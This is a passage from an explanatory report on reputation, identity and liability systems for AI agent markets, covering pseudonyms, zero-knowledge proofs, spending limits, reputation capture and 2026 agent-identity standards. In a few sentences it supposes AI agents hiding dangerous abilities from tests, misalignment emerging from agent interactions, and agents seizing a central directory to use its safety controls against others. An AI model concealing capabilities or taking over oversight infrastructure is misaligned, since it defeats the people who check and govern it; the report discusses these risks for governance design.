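If a market links each agent to its principal, it can count a thousand fake customers run by one principal as a single customer, and a cheat cannot simply return under a new name. Courts and outsiders can also pursue the principal. These protections are only as strong as the check on the principal's identity, since a determined cheat might register a new company.

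Tracking agents' reputations can reduce their users' privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find an affordable flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline would normally learn only that somebody had looked at flights. If services could link all of an agent's activity to its user, they could also learn about the medical condition and the interview.

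*Virtual Agent Economies* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its whole budget, which a seller might use to raise the price. It could also prove that it has a verified owner without naming the owner.

Reputation becomes impossible if agents present a fresh, unlinkable proof in every transaction, because buyers cannot tell that today's seller delivered a garbled manual last month. A reasonable compromise is to give each principal one lasting pseudonym per market, like Friedman and Resnick's lifetime names, from an issuer that can reveal the owner to a court. The drawback is that hackers and governments would then target the issuer.

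Registration also excludes people who cannot easily prove who they are. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions alternatives, such as networks in which verified people vouch for others, and iris scans that confirm a person has not registered before. Vouching is open to collusion, and many people would refuse an iris scan.

### Validation, spending limits and liability

An independent validator could check what customers cannot, such as the quality of a Finnish translation, though the seller would need a new certificate each time the model changed. Reid and colleagues point out that one example proves an agent has a dangerous ability, but no number of tests can prove that it lacks an ability it has a reason to hide. If safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, unsafe agents will undercut safe ones unless customers pay extra for the certificate.

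Spending limits require no information about the seller, so they suit unknown agents best. A limit has to cover all unknown sellers together, because one party can use many names. A buyer that can spend at most $500 on all new sellers combined can lose at most $500 to them. AgentValve enforces a similar limit across a whole network. Tight limits also restrict what an agent can do and keep honest newcomers from getting large orders.

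The firm can use reputation scores to choose which stranger to try and a limit on order size to control how much it risks. If a score were faked, the firm would then lose a small order instead of a large one.

Liability matters most where the victim is not a customer and leaves no rating. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. But the liable party can be hard to find. *Virtual Agent Economies* lists seven possible causes of harm: a faulty model, faulty software around the model, bad input data, a malicious request from a user, an attack by another agent, misalignment that arises from agents' interactions, and failed safeguards. The developer might be responsible for a faulty model, but nobody in particular may be responsible for misalignment that arises from interactions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of coordinated agents as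 a single legal entity, as the law treats a company.

A court can award damages that far exceed the value of a reputation, but the victim can collect them only if the principal can pay. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer that charged careless operators more would in effect run a reputation system with its own money at stake. A small operator might find the premium as hard to afford as a deposit.

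### Reputations that entrench early leaders

A seller with 90 good deliveries and 10 bad ones scores 0.89. A newcomer that gets 98 per cent of its orders right starts at 0.50, so a buyer that always picks the highest score would never try it. The newcomer needs eight good orders in a row to overtake the established seller. If buyers reserve one order in ten for newcomers, as the peers in the EigenTrust simulations did, this takes about 80 orders in total. If 50 newcomers share the reserved orders equally, it takes about 4,000.

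Well-regarded agents attract more customers, who leave more ratings, so their lead grows regardless of the quality of their work. Reid and colleagues call this reputation capture. Money can strengthen the effect. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, and warns that their owners could spend the profits on even better agents.

Reid and colleagues suggest corrective measures such as ceilings or resets. A ceiling on how many past orders count seems safer, because a reset would also wipe out the records of known cheats. Reserving some orders for newcomers exposes buyers to a few bad deliveries but also lets them discover better sellers.

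Whoever runs a reputation system also gains power. The central directory in *Distributional AGI Safety* could exclude an agent from the whole market, and the paper acknowledges that powerful people, or the AI agents themselves, might take control of the directory and use its safety controls against others. In the design by Hu and colleagues, the regulators also hold the raw records of every agent's actions. Open registries avoid a single gatekeeper, but most buyers will probably rely on a few popular scoring services, which could then favour some sellers over others. Competing scoring services that use the same public records would limit this power better than a single official score, if the records contain enough honest reports.

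### Agent identity in late 2026

Official work in 2026 concentrated on establishing who an agent is and what it may do. A reputation system needs this information but does not supply it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on agent standards in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). That month it also published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), written for a conference talk in November, reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

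In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that US government agencies also lacked a unified system for identifying their own AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). His office planned to start testing tools that autumn to give agents what amounts to a digital birth certificate.

Several groups were working on open standards:

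- The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took in the Agent Name Service on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The service links an agent to an Internet domain name, a certificate and a public log. Its specifications were still drafts, as Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states. The sample name on that page includes a version number, which could help buyers keep separate records for separate versions if owners update it honestly.
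- GLEIF, the foundation behind the identification codes that companies use in financial markets, proposed tying agents to verified organisations, as reported by McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*.
- In April, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name, Know Your Agent Operating System, for an agent identity framework that the foundation had received as a donation.
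- Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers, joined a project to show who stands behind an agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*.

Flanagan reports that working groups at an Internet Engineering Task Force meeting in San Francisco were still discussing how to identify software and its running copies. Payment companies had moved faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

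Open markets still lacked a credential issuer that everyone trusted. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. In August they knew of no equivalent for agents and no organisation with the standing and money to create one. They also found no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential had been withdrawn. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works badly for long-running agents, the ones most able to build a reputation.
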